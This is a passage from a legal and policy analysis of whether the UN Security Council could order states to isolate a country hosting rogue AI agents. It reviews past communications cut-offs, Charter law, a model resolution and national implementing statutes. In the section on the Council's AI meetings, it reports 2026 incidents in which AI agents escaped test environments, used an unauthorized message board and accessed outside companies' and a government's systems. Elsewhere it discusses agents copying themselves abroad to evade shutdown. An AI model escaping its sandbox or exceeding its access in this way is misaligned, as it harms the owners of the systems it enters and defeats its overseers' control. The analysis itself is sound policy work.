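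RTS also had a satellite channel, which reached viewers abroad through Eutelsat. Eutelsat is now a French company, but in 1999 it was an organization of European states, including Yugoslavia. Western governments pressed it to drop the channel, and on 26 May it did. Yugoslavia protested that it was a member and part-owner. The protest had some force, because a member can expect an organization to follow its own treaty, while an ordinary customer has only a contract. But Eutelsat was closing a service on its own satellites and didn't need to interfere with anything in Serbia, where RTS could still use its surviving ground transmitters.

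The two decisions are consistent if receiving information is distinguished from sending it. Western governments wanted Serbs to receive information from outside, but they also wanted to stop the Serbs' government from sending its own. A complete interruption would have achieved the second aim but defeated the first.

### Russia: Ukraine's requests and the replies

Ukraine came closer than anyone else in these cases to asking for a national cut-off. Russia launched its full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022 and the next day vetoed a Security Council resolution deploring it. The General Assembly then took up the war. On 28 February Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, wrote to the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names and numerical addresses.

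Fedorov asked ICANN to revoke the Russian domains .ru, .рф and .su, help cancel the security certificates of websites that used them, and shut down the root servers in Russia, which help computers look up domain names. He also asked RIPE NCC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia, to withdraw the addresses of its Russian members. He argued that Russia was using the internet for propaganda and cyberattacks, and that the measures would help people find reliable information elsewhere.

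He did not identify a rule that obliged either organization to agree. Neither is a UN body or a party to the Charter, and a request from one government does not bind them. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused on 2 March. He wrote that ICANN was a technical coordinator with no authority to impose sanctions, and that its policies did not let it disconnect a country's domains on its own initiative. Other organizations issue the certificates, so ICANN could not cancel them, and independent operators run most of the root servers.

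RIPE NCC also refused. Its board held that wars and political disputes should not affect people's means of communication, including the registration of addresses. The registry is an association under Dutch law, and its rules allow it to withdraw a member's addresses only on limited grounds, such as unpaid fees, false information or a Dutch court order, and not because of what the member's government has done. RIPE NCC does have to obey EU sanctions, however, and it froze the registrations of some sanctioned organizations, which could still use their addresses but could no longer transfer them.

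Both organizations had good grounds in their own rules to refuse, and they also had an institutional interest in doing so. If ICANN had removed .ru at Ukraine's request, other governments would have sent similar requests, and countries that distrust an American corporation would have had a good reason to build a separate system. This is a serious reason for ICANN to refuse such requests, but it does not mean that a government could never compel it. ICANN is subject to American law and RIPE NCC to Dutch and EU law, so a binding order from those authorities would have raised legal questions that Ukraine's request did not.

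The measures would not have cut Russia off either. Removing the domains would have made Russian websites and email addresses hard to reach by name, but computers could still have exchanged traffic using numerical addresses. If those numerical addresses had been withdrawn, each foreign network would have decided whether to keep accepting traffic from them. Software agents could store the addresses they needed, so asking ICANN to act would be a poor first step even if it were willing to help.

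In an open letter published on 10 March, a group of internet specialists, including Bill Woodcock, said they considered it disproportionate to disconnect a whole population. They suggested that networks could instead agree to block the addresses of military and propaganda agencies, using a published list that operators would be free to ignore. The group recognized that operators can act without an order, and that they would want a common procedure before they did.

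### The carriers that left

Two large American carriers reduced Russia's connections. Cogent told its Russian customers it would end their service on 4 March, citing the invasion, the sanctions and the uncertain security situation. Its chief executive said he did not want to keep ordinary Russians offline, but was afraid someone would use Cogent's network for cyberattacks. Lumen, one of the main suppliers of international transit to Russian networks, announced on 8 March that it would disconnect its network in Russia because it feared action by the Russian state.

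No government had ordered the companies to leave. They relied on their contracts and their own assessment of the risks, so the ITU's rules on suspension, which govern decisions by states, were barely relevant.

Russia stayed online because its carriers could buy transit from other companies, and the largest had equipment in European cities where they could exchange traffic directly with foreign networks. Some traffic continued to pass through Lumen's network outside Russia. The withdrawals left Russia with fewer and perhaps slower connections.

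### The EU ban on RT and Sputnik

On 1 March 2022, EU governments adopted a regulation that banned operators from broadcasting, or helping to broadcast, content from Sputnik and several RT channels, all controlled by the Russian state. The ban took effect the next day and covered cable, satellite, internet providers and video platforms. The regulation also suspended the outlets' licences. The EU acted under its own foreign policy power to adopt sanctions, so it did not need a Security Council resolution, which Russia could have vetoed.

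RT France sued within a week. It argued that the EU had no legal authority to ban a broadcaster, had not heard its side first, and had violated freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, rejected the whole case on 27 July 2022, sitting as a Grand Chamber of fifteen judges.

The judges accepted that the ban seriously interfered with freedom of expression. They upheld it mainly because RT was under Russian state control and was broadcasting in support of a military aggression, and because the ban was temporary and reversible. RT France could still do research and interviews in the EU and sell its programmes elsewhere. The judges did not think milder measures, such as an on-screen warning, would have worked as well. They also considered the situation urgent enough to excuse the EU from hearing RT France before imposing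 the ban. To support their view of the broadcasts, they cited the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which requires states to prohibit propaganda for war.

The judgment is useful to a government that wants to block an identified source quickly. It would be much less useful for cutting off a country's communications, because most of its reasoning concerns what RT broadcast and who controlled it, and that reasoning would not apply to a foreign hospital's email or a family's video calls.

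Later that year, Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, wanted Eutelsat to stop carrying three Russian channels that many people in Russia watched by satellite. The French media regulator at first said that it had no jurisdiction. France's highest administrative court told it to reconsider, and on 14 December 2022 the regulator ordered Eutelsat to drop the channels. In 1999 governments had needed to persuade Eutelsat, which was then an organization with Yugoslavia as a member, but by 2022 it was a private company in France that a national regulator could instruct.

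### The Council's own demands about broadcasts

After the Rwandan genocide, the Council began to address hate broadcasts, mostly by telling governments what it expected of them. In resolution 1161 of April 1998, it urged states to cooperate in countering broadcasts that incited genocide and violence in the region, but it did not require them to act or specify jamming or any other method.

The Council was firmer in Resolution 1572 of November 2004, on Côte d'Ivoire. The country was divided by civil war, and state radio and television had been stirring up hostility towards foreigners and opponents of the government. Acting under Chapter VII, the Council demanded that the Ivorian authorities stop all broadcasts "inciting hatred, intolerance and violence" and asked UN peacekeepers to monitor the media more closely. The resolution also imposed an arms embargo and provided for a travel ban and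 asset freeze on individuals, including people who publicly incited hatred and violence.

The Council could thus punish the speakers directly, but it did not order anyone else to interrupt the signal, so a government that disobeyed the demand could have kept broadcasting. In these cases, this was the closest the Council came to acting against communications, but it fell short of an order under the communications clause of Article 41. In resolution 1738 of 2006, the Council said that, when authorizing future missions, it was willing to consider steps against broadcasts that incited genocide and other grave crimes, but it did not specify those steps.

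### How the cases compare

| Proposal | Who wanted it | Legal basis | Who decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jam RTLM, 1994 | Dallaire, some US officials, Senator Kennedy | None agreed; lawyers thought the UN would probably need Chapter VII | US government | Refused |
| End Yugoslavia's US satellite internet links, 1999 | Nobody openly; a feared effect of sanctions | US sanctions law | US government | Links stayed open |
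| Remove RTS from satellites, 1999 | Western governments | Eutelsat's control of its own service | Eutelsat | Removed |
| Withdraw Russian domains and addresses, 2022 | Ukraine | None that bound the recipients | ICANN and RIPE NCC | Refused |
| End transit to Russian customers, 2022 | The carriers themselves | Private contracts | Cogent and Lumen | Partly carried out |
| Ban RT and Sputnik, 2022 | EU governments | EU sanctions law | EU governments | Carried out and upheld in court |

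All the measures carried out were narrower than a national cut-off. Eutelsat removed one broadcaster's channel, the carriers withdrew their own services, and the EU banned a list of outlets. Even Ukraine's request, the broadest, concerned internet names and addresses and would have left the cables in place.

None of the measures rested on an Article 41 order to interrupt communications, but the reasons differed. Nobody seems to have asked the Council to jam RTLM, although the Council was already acting under Chapter VII and no permanent member had threatened a veto. In 1999 the governments with influence over Yugoslavia's links preferred to keep them open. The veto was clearly decisive only in 2022, because Russia could have blocked an order to isolate itself. The lack of an order is therefore weak evidence that states think the Council lacks this power.

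The measures that succeeded also came from bodies that already controlled the service. Eutelsat could turn off a channel on its own satellites, and the EU could give orders to operators in its own market. ICANN and RIPE NCC had no comparable authority over Russia's connections, and the American lawyers in 1994 were considering interference with someone else's station. Governments that wanted to isolate a host state would find the EU's regulation the most useful model of the six, because it bound operators in 27 countries within a day. But the EU could list RT and Sputnik by name, whereas a government trying to block rogue agents might not know which traffic came from the agents.

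## Could the Council lawfully isolate a country that hosts rogue agents?

The Security Council could probably order states to isolate a country that hosts rogue agents, even if that country had broken no law. It would first have to find under Article 39 that the situation was a threat to the peace, and it does not appear to have ever made such a finding about AI. Its past practice gives it good grounds to do so if the agents were killing people or disabling vital services abroad, but much weaker grounds if they were only stealing data or money.

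### Can software threaten the peace?

Article 39 does not specify who must be behind a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Governments usually understand aggression as one state's serious use of military force against another, although de Souza Dias points to a 1977 resolution in which the Council applied the idea to a non-state group. The Council can more easily find a threat to the peace, because that category covers dangers that have not yet led to fighting.

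The Council has applied the label "threat to the peace" very broadly, including to piracy, drug trafficking and famine. But de Souza Dias concludes that even for unconventional threats, the Council has looked for at least an indirect link to armed conflict, violence or material harm to people, objects or the environment. Agents that shut down a hospital or a power grid would meet that test, but emptying bank accounts might not be enough. De Souza Dias thinks the Council could eventually accept severe economic or data losses as sufficient.

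Three earlier resolutions offer analogies for software that has no state or army behind it. Resolution 1373, adopted seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, treated every act of international terrorism as a threat to the peace. It required every state to deny terrorists a safe haven and to stop them from using its territory against other countries. This fits rogue agents quite well, since they too might attack one country from another without belonging to either government. Unlike agents, terrorists are people, whom a state can arrest and perhaps deter. However, Article 39 does not require an intention to do harm, and a state can deny agents a haven by switching off the computers they run on.

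Resolution 1540, of April 2004, is more useful where the agents have not yet done much damage. Without waiting for an attack, the Council found that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons was a threat to the peace, and required states to prohibit non-state actors from acquiring them. This supports the argument that the Council may act against a dangerous capability before anyone uses it. The argument would be strongest if there were evidence that the agents could make a biological weapon, which the Council already regards as a threat when people do it. It is a better argument than claiming that the agents are themselves non-state actors. The resolution defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity" acting without a state's lawful authority, and counting software as an "entity" seems a stretch, because the drafters wanted states to pass criminal laws against these actors.

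In Resolution 2177 of September 2014, the Council found that the unprecedented extent of the Ebola outbreak in Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea was a threat to international peace and security. This is the best precedent for a host state that cannot get rid of its rogue agents, because a virus has no aims and no government behind it, and it spreads by copying itself. The Council tied its finding to the risk of unrest in countries that had recently come out of civil wars. A finding about rogue agents would probably need a similar explanation of how the harm could lead to conflict or instability.

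The Ebola resolution, Resolution 2177, is also the best text for opponents of a cut-off. The Council imposed no coercive measures, expressed concern about the isolation of the affected countries, and called on other states to lift their general travel and border restrictions. The resolution therefore supports finding a threat to the peace, but it does not support isolating a country in response. A defender of the cut-off could reply that health experts thought closed borders did little to contain Ebola and kept aid workers out, whereas closing data links might stop agents from spreading. The Council would need evidence for that claim.

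The Council sometimes stops short of a finding under Article 39. In 2020 it described the COVID-19 pandemic as "likely to endanger" international peace and security. That phrase comes from Chapter VI of the Charter, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and does not authorize binding measures under Article 41. A resolution on rogue agents that used this wording would leave every state free to keep its links open.

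### The objection that the Council would be stretching its mandate

If every serious danger is a threat to the peace, Article 39 no longer limits the Council. Its fifteen members could then make rules for the whole world on any subject, provided none of the five permanent members used its veto. India raised a version of this objection in 2004, when it warned against the Council legislating for all states through resolution 1540. Russia and India made a related argument in December 2021 against a draft resolution on climate change and security, which Russia vetoed.

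The objection is serious, and the judges in *Tadić* accepted that the Council's discretion under Article 39 has limits. But it applies much better to broad uses of the power than to narrow ones. If the Council declared AI in general a threat to the peace and prescribed permanent safety rules for every developer, it would be doing roughly what India feared. An order against particular agents that were attacking hospitals from a particular country would be narrower than resolution 1540, which imposed lasting duties on all states. A reasonable limit would be to require the link to violence or material harm that de Souza Dias found in the Council's practice.

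De Souza Dias instead questions whether the Council should make such findings, since they could politicize or militarize a technical incident. Once the Council has found a threat to the peace, it can also authorize force under Article 42. Governments that would accept a cut-off might therefore hesitate to support the finding it requires.

### What the Council has done about AI

Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. In October 2024, the Council issued a presidential statement on science and technology that pledged to consider scientific advances more systematically, and that December the United States convened the second formal meeting on AI. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a briefing from an independent group that follows the Council, found that some members wanted the Council to anticipate threats from new technology, while others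 preferred to leave the subject to the General Assembly and specialized forums.

South Korea held a third meeting, an open debate, on 24 September 2025. The official UN summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, includes a warning from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that humans could lose control of AI. The American representative rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI, and listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that endanger progress.

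On 23 September 2026, France convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, briefed the members alongside the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models.

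The meeting followed several incidents in which AI agents broke into other people's systems. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their test environments during an internal evaluation and entered Hugging Face's systems. Stanciuc reports that Hugging Face's investigators counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an article from New York University's Center on International Cooperation (NYU CIC), adds that the agents coordinated through an unauthorized message board.

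OpenAI also confirmed that its agents were involved in an earlier incident at the software repository RubyGems in May. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached outside systems during similar tests. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June. The agent had accessed both public and non-public material, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026).

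None of these incidents would have justified isolating a country, though they make the danger easier to believe. The agents belonged to companies that could switch them off, so they were only briefly outside anyone's control. No government sheltered them or refused to act. The known harm was intrusion and access to data, which is close to the lower limit of what the Council has treated as a threat to the peace. The companies were also American, so if their agents had kept running in American data centres, the host state would have been a permanent member of the Council, able to veto any measures against it.

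The permanent members differed sharply at the September meeting. Shang and Tan's report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), briefly describes all five positions. *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026) has more on the American and Chinese speeches, and *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности — Постпредство РФ* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, covers the Russian speech at length.

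| Permanent member | Position on 23 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| China | AI should be a shared asset for humanity; major powers must not use it for "digital hegemony"; companies should accept public oversight |
| France | States should write common rules within the UN and create a global mechanism for governing AI |
| Russia | The Council is the wrong forum; specialized bodies should discuss AI by consensus, and each state should decide how to keep it under human control |
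| United Kingdom | Governments must ensure that AI is safe and companies are transparent, and must guard better against accidents |
| United States | Rapid progress is no reason to pause; no international controls |

France made the most direct legal argument. According to NYU CIC, it told the Council that AI falls within the Council's responsibilities because it puts dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise within more people's reach. This is essentially the reasoning of resolution 1540. Liberia, an elected member, went further and said any technology affecting war, sovereignty and geopolitical stability was "squarely within the purview of the Council".

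Russia's deputy representative, Alexander Repkin, objected that Western states dominate the Council and would use it to entrench their lead in AI, while Africa, Asia and Latin America would hardly be heard. He wanted a separate UN mechanism on information security to deal with cyberattacks that use AI. His objection has some merit, since most of the countries that would have to carry out a cut-off have no seat on the Council. But a body that works by consensus cannot order anyone to close a link, and it would move too slowly for an emergency.

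None of these accounts has a permanent member discussing whether to isolate a country, so the speeches don't show how any member would vote on it. The day before the meeting, President Trump told the General Assembly that his government firmly opposed any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). A government could hold that view and still support a single emergency order against agents attacking it from abroad. Repkin himself listed timely intervention and the deactivation of systems among the ways to keep AI under human control. Britain has since called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Britain could cite that principle, but it doesn't provide a procedure for isolating a country.

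The Council does not appear to have adopted any resolution devoted to AI. Security Council Report's list of Council documents on the subject up to August 2025 contains one presidential statement and the records of two meetings, but no resolution. NYU CIC's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* (September 2026) calls the implications of AI for Article 39 findings "underdeveloped" and notes that the permanent members lack the consensus even to add a new agenda item. At the Council's open debate on 24 November, Secretary-General António Guterres appealed to members, saying the Council had a "special duty" to stop competition over new technologies from destabilizing peace (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)), but they have made no finding under Article 39.

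States have struggled to agree even on non-binding texts. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that Council members prepared a presidential statement on terrorism for 11 September 2026 after tense talks, partly over new language about technology. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports that a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance in November by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The draft excludes military uses. Even if the full Assembly adopts it, it would be a recommendation and could not serve as the finding that Article 39 requires.

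### Does the host state have to be at fault?

The Council does not need to show that the host state has broken international law. Under Article 39, it determines whether peace is in danger, and under Article 41 it can choose measures in response. The jurist Hans Kelsen pointed out in 1950 that enforcement under the Charter is meant to maintain or restore peace, which is not always the same as upholding the law. The Council has acted accordingly, imposing an arms embargo on Yugoslavia in 1991 with the Yugoslav government's agreement and another on Somalia in 1992, when that country had no functioning government to hold responsible.

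The host state's responsibility still affects what the Council can sensibly demand, whether the state owes compensation, and what other governments may do to it if the Council does not act. It would surely also affect how members vote, because isolating a government that protects the agents is easier to defend than isolating one that has asked for help.

The main legal standard comes from the *Corfu Channel* case, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1949. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters, killing 44 sailors. The court did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but held it responsible because it must have known about them and had not warned passing ships. The court said every state has a duty "not to allow knowingly its territory" to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. Lawyers call this a duty of due diligence.

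The court also said that control over a territory does not by itself show that a government knew what was happening there. But because outsiders cannot investigate inside another state, they may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, which would help the victims of rogue agents. If the agents ran in a data centre, this evidence could include traffic logs kept abroad, payments for electricity and chips, or the host country's failure to react to repeated warnings.

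De Souza Dias applies the duty of due diligence to the SolarWinds hack, a large intrusion into American government and company systems that the United States blamed on Russia. Even if Russia had played no part, the two countries could still have had a dispute over whether Russia had failed to prevent the use of its territory. Governments disagree about whether due diligence is binding in cyberspace. France and the Netherlands accept that it is, while the United States and Israel have been more doubtful. UN expert groups have endorsed a similar standard only as a voluntary norm.

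*A complicit host state.* If a government directs the agents' attacks, the attacks are its own acts. Responsibility is harder to establish if the government gives the agents computers and legal protection but lets them choose their own targets. Under the usual test, a state is responsible for a private group's operation only if it had effective control over that operation. The rule also refers to persons and groups of persons, and no court has decided how it applies to software. A government could still become responsible by endorsing the attacks as its own. The International Court of Justice held Iran responsible on this basis after its government approved the 1979 occupation of the American embassy. Even if the attacks were not attributed to the government, it would be in breach of due diligence because it knew about the agents and could have stopped them.

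An unwilling host state's position depends on what it knew and what it could reasonably have done. If victims sent it server addresses and logs and it ignored them, it would have little defence, but if they sent only a general accusation based on secret intelligence, it could fairly ask for more evidence. The harm that acting would do to the host state also counts to some extent. Its government might reasonably take a day to move its own hospitals' records off a data centre before shutting it down, but a month's delay would be hard to justify while the agents were attacking hospitals elsewhere.

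A host state that tries and fails to stop the agents has not broken its duty, which requires only reasonable effort. But *Corfu Channel* also concerned a failure to warn, and almost any government can send a warning. If a host state discovered the agents and concealed their presence for fear of embarrassment, it would probably be at fault even if it could not remove them. If it warned everyone promptly, it would have done nothing wrong, but the Council could still order its isolation.

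That last result is harsh, though not unusual in a quarantine. The Council could soften it by asking for the host state's consent first, promising technical help, and stating in the resolution that it was not accusing the government of anything.

### Would a cut-off help if copies were already running elsewhere?

The Council would not have to prove that a cut-off was necessary, but its members would want to know what it could achieve.

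Time is the most obvious problem. The Council can act quickly by diplomatic standards. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Council condemned the invasion the same day and imposed sanctions four days later. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems took about 3,500 actions a day. At that rate, agents would take about 14,000 actions in four days, and they might need only a few of those to copy themselves abroad.

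Bengio told the Council in September that it faced a danger "that does not respect the borders we defend", according to The News International. If he is right, isolating one country may come too late to contain the agents, but its effect depends heavily on where the copies are. Suppose the agents are using 10,000 specialized chips, with 9,000 in the host state and 1,000 spread over twenty other countries. A cut-off would separate the agents in the host state from their victims and most of their income. It would not affect the other 1,000 chips, and the agents could rebuild from there if those countries' governments did nothing.

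A cut-off therefore makes most sense together with a duty on every state to find and shut down the copies on its own territory. Meanwhile, closed links would keep copies in the host state from spreading back to countries that had just removed them. This suggests that isolating a single country could be worth the harm either at the very beginning, before the agents have spread, or near the end, when most countries have removed them and the host state is the last place they can run. In between, with active copies in dozens of places, isolating one country would do a lot of damage for a fairly small benefit.

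Published proposals mostly deal with situations other than a country hosting rogue agents. Vermeer's RAND paper on global technical options considered an AI that had already spread worldwide. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI, argued in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was thinking of a country that trained powerful AI in defiance of an international ban. Bombing a data centre would fall under Article 42 or self-defence. It would also be much narrower than a national cut-off in one respect, since the rest of the country would stay connected.

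De Souza Dias suggests milder measures that the Council could order or recommend in cyber cases, including emergency shutdown systems and customer checks by cryptocurrency exchanges. Similar checks by companies that rent out computing power would make it harder for agents to earn money and buy new capacity, wherever they were. These measures would take weeks or months to work, so they could supplement an emergency order but not replace it.

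A cut-off could also make the agents harder to remove. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the Council that his company had defended itself using a Chinese AI model because comparable American tools were more restricted (Reuters). A host state without foreign links would lose access to many such tools and to the experts who use them. If its government could not remove the agents alone, a complete interruption might defeat its own purpose unless the Council kept open a closely supervised channel for technical help.

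### A model resolution

Suppose rogue agents running in state H have disabled hospital systems in two other countries, and several patients have died. Logs from the hospitals point to three data centres in H. H's government says it is investigating, but after two days all three data centres are still online. A Council resolution could have the following operative paragraphs.

| Paragraph | Outline of the text | Contestable? |
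|---|---|---|
| 1. Finding | *Determines* that the attacks by rogue agents operating from H, and the risk that the agents will spread, are a threat to international peace and security | Yes: the evidence, and the Council's mandate |
| 2. Demand | *Demands* that H disconnect the three data centres within 24 hours, preserve their records and admit a technical team | Yes: H may be unable to comply |
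| 3. Copies elsewhere | *Decides* that all states shall search for copies of the agents on their territory and shut them down | Somewhat: how thorough a search |
| 4. Suspension | *Decides* that all states shall immediately suspend telecommunications with H, including transit, apart from the exemptions in an annex | Yes: the scope and the timing |
| 5. No force | *Affirms* that the resolution does not authorize force, or operations inside H's networks without its consent | Hardly |
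| 6. Review | *Decides* that the suspension shall end after 14 days unless the Council renews it | Yes: who can block what |
| 7. Early end | *Decides* that the suspension shall end sooner if the technical team reports that H has shut down or contained the agents | Yes: the standard of proof |

Paragraph 1 identifies the agents, not H's conduct, as the threat. This avoids an argument about blame during the crisis, and it works for all three kinds of host state. The deaths link the threat to material harm. Evidence would be a harder problem, because the Council has no technical staff of its own for such questions, and NYU CIC lists access to expertise and the attribution of responsibility among the Council's main gaps. The Council would have to rely on the hospitals, on companies, or on its members' intelligence services. After the American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003, many governments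 would not accept intelligence findings without seeing the underlying data.

Speakers who briefed the Council in September proposed measures that would help here. Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a notification system for incidents that matter for global security. Delangue suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents did (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). The argument over paragraph 1 could easily last longer than the emergency unless arrangements like these are in place to let the Council compare H's agents with earlier ones within hours.

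The demand in paragraph 2 suits a government that can obey it. If H is clearly unable to disconnect the data centres, the Council should replace the demand with an offer of help and a request for access. It should probably keep the duty to preserve records in either case, because a complicit government would be tempted to destroy them.

Under paragraph 4 the suspension starts at once, before H's 24 hours have run out. Diplomats would normally prefer to set a deadline first, so that the threat of isolation could persuade H to comply. That order is right for putting pressure on H, but if the aim is to contain the agents, a public 24-hour warning would give them a day to leave. The sponsors would have to decide which aim mattered more, and it would be more honest to state their choice in the text. The paragraph's scope is just as open to dispute. A narrower version could block only the three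 data centres, but it would miss agents that had already moved to other computers in H.

Paragraph 3 would attract less opposition in principle, because each state would be acting within its own territory, but some governments would ask what counts as a sufficient search. A country with a few data centres could check them in days, one with thousands would need longer, and a poor country might need outside help to check any.

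The end date in paragraph 6 determines who benefits if the Council's permanent members disagree. If the suspension lasted until the Council lifted it, one permanent member could keep H offline for years by vetoing its removal. If it ended automatically after 14 days, one permanent member could reconnect H by vetoing the renewal, even if the agents were still active. Because the measure disconnects a whole population, automatic expiry seems the better default. Fourteen days may be too short if the technical team needs a month, so the sponsors might have to accept 30.

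Paragraph 7 may be the hardest to write, because nobody can prove that no copy of an agent remains anywhere in a country, and a condition of complete removal could therefore isolate H indefinitely. The Council could set conditions the team can check, such as that the three data centres are offline, that the team has inspected other large ones, and that foreign networks have recorded no attacks from the agents through the remaining supervised links for ten days. States could then restore service in stages, starting with the routes easiest to monitor. Capable agents might wait out the ten days, which is a reason to reopen the links gradually and to let the Council close them again quickly.

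## Carrying out an order: national law, human rights and neighbouring countries

A Security Council order to suspend telecommunications would bind governments, but most of the people who would have to switch off the equipment work for private companies, which the Council cannot instruct directly. In 1976 an American appeals court refused to let private citizens enforce a resolution on Namibia, because the resolution addressed governments and gave individuals no rights. Each government therefore needs a national law that lets it give orders to its operators, and some of these laws grant much broader powers than others.

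### Three American laws

The United States has had a law for carrying out Article 41 measures since 1945, the year the Charter was signed. When the Council calls on the country to apply such measures, section 5 of the *United Nations Participation Act*, in the U.S. Code, lets the president "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" communications with a foreign country, completely or in part. The section repeats most of Article 41's list and covers every person and all property under American jurisdiction. That would include a cable station in New Jersey, and probably the service that an American satellite company provides abroad. Because the power applies "notwithstanding the provisions of any other law", a carrier could not refuse by citing another statute that requires it to serve its customers. Anyone who wilfully violates an order under the section can be imprisoned.

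Section 5 lets the president act only on a Council decision, not a recommendation, and only "to the extent necessary" to apply the measures. If the Council ordered states to block three data centres, the president could not use section 5 to cut off the whole country. Because the president "may" act but does not have to, doing nothing would breach the Charter but not the statute. Congress can also undo the measures, as it did when it let companies import Rhodesian chrome. In *Diggs v. Shultz* (1972), a court accepted that this broke America's obligations to the UN but held that Congress was entitled to do it.

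Presidents more often impose sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which does not require a Council decision, but it would be a poor basis for a cut-off. According to *Presidential authorities*, in the U.S. Code, the president may not use IEEPA to regulate, "directly or indirectly", any personal communication that transfers nothing of value. The act also exempts the import and export of information in any medium. The president can override a similar exemption for donated food and medicine in some circumstances, but not the one for communications. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) repeats the exemption for personal communications in American sanctions on Russia. In 2020, federal judges relied on IEEPA's exemptions to block restrictions on the video app TikTok.

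A message between two rogue agents is hardly "personal", so IEEPA might allow a government to block it if a carrier could pick it out. An order to close a whole cable would also stop family calls and would almost certainly exceed the president's power under IEEPA. However, the exemption for personal messages restricts only the authority IEEPA grants, so it would not weaken an order under section 5. A careful president might cite both laws, because IEEPA protects people who comply in good faith from being sued and section 5 does not.

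Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 provides a third set of powers. The president may close radio stations after proclaiming a national emergency, but may close wire communication facilities, including cables, only in a state or threat of war involving the United States. Satellite ground stations would therefore be easier to shut than cables. Lawyers could argue about whether an attack by software that serves no government amounts to a threat of war. A Council decision would avoid that argument, which would help a president who already wanted to close the links.

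### Britain, the European Union and others

In Britain, the *United Nations Act 1946* lets the government carry out Article 41 measures by Order in Council, a form of legislation that ministers draft and the monarch approves. The order may contain whatever appears "necessary or expedient" to apply the measures effectively, including criminal penalties. Britain now imposes most sanctions under a 2018 act, but the 1946 act is still in force.

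The 1946 act gives ministers less power than its broad wording suggests. In *Ahmed* (2010), the British Supreme Court struck down an order that froze the assets of people whom ministers merely suspected of terrorism. The Council had not required freezes based on suspicion alone, and the judges held that the act's general words did not let ministers restrict basic rights beyond what the Council demanded. Parliament passed emergency legislation within weeks. A British order that cut off a host state would be fairly safe from legal challenge if it followed the resolution closely, but vulnerable if ministers added restrictions of their own.

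Several other countries copied the British model. Regulations made under New Zealand's *United Nations Act 1946* remain valid even if they conflict with another act of parliament. India's *United Nations (Security Council) Act, 1947* allows orders that take effect outside India, which could affect an Indian company with equipment abroad.

To carry out an order, EU governments would first adopt a foreign policy decision, normally by unanimity. They would then adopt a regulation by qualified majority under Article 215 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which would bind operators directly. Article 215 covers the interruption of "economic and financial relations" and does not mention communications, but the EU's General Court accepted it as a basis for the ban on RT, and selling transit or telephone service is plainly an economic activity. The article applies less clearly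 to government networks, or to universities that exchange research data without payment.

One reluctant government could block the EU's decision, but the others would still be bound by the Security Council's order as members of the UN. They could still act under national law, and Article 347 of the same treaty provides for them to consult one another if they do. The EU would then have a patchwork of national orders, which would be worrying because a carrier in one country can easily pass traffic to a carrier in the next.

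### States without a suitable law, or the will to use one

A government cannot excuse a breach of the Charter by pointing to gaps in its own law. It could often comply anyway, since it might own the main operator or have the right to suspend service under the operator's licence. If neither is true, it could ask its companies to disconnect voluntarily, but they would risk lawsuits from customers whose contracts they had broken. The simplest remedy is to pass a law before an emergency, because drafting one after it starts could take longer than the emergency lasts.

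A government that refuses to enforce the order is a harder problem. The Council could condemn it or impose sanctions on it too, although South Africa and Portugal ignored the measures against Southern Rhodesia without facing such penalties. The Council could also require other states to refuse host-state traffic relayed by the defiant country. But operators would face the same difficulty as with calls relayed through South Africa, and might have to cut off the defiant country's population as well to block that traffic.

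### The human rights tests

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects everyone's freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". A government may restrict this freedom only by law, and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. The restriction must also be proportionate. According to *Internet shutdowns* (2022), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), it must also be the least intrusive option available, and the government must prove that it meets all these conditions.

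OHCHR concluded that shutdowns very rarely pass these tests and that blanket ones "can never be justified". It allowed that a government might block a particular service in the most exceptional circumstances. Even then, the measure should:

- have a clear basis in published law;
- be necessary for a legitimate aim;
- be as narrow as possible in time, area and the services affected;
- have prior approval from a court or other independent body;
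- come with advance notice to the public and operators;
- be open to challenge afterwards by the people affected.

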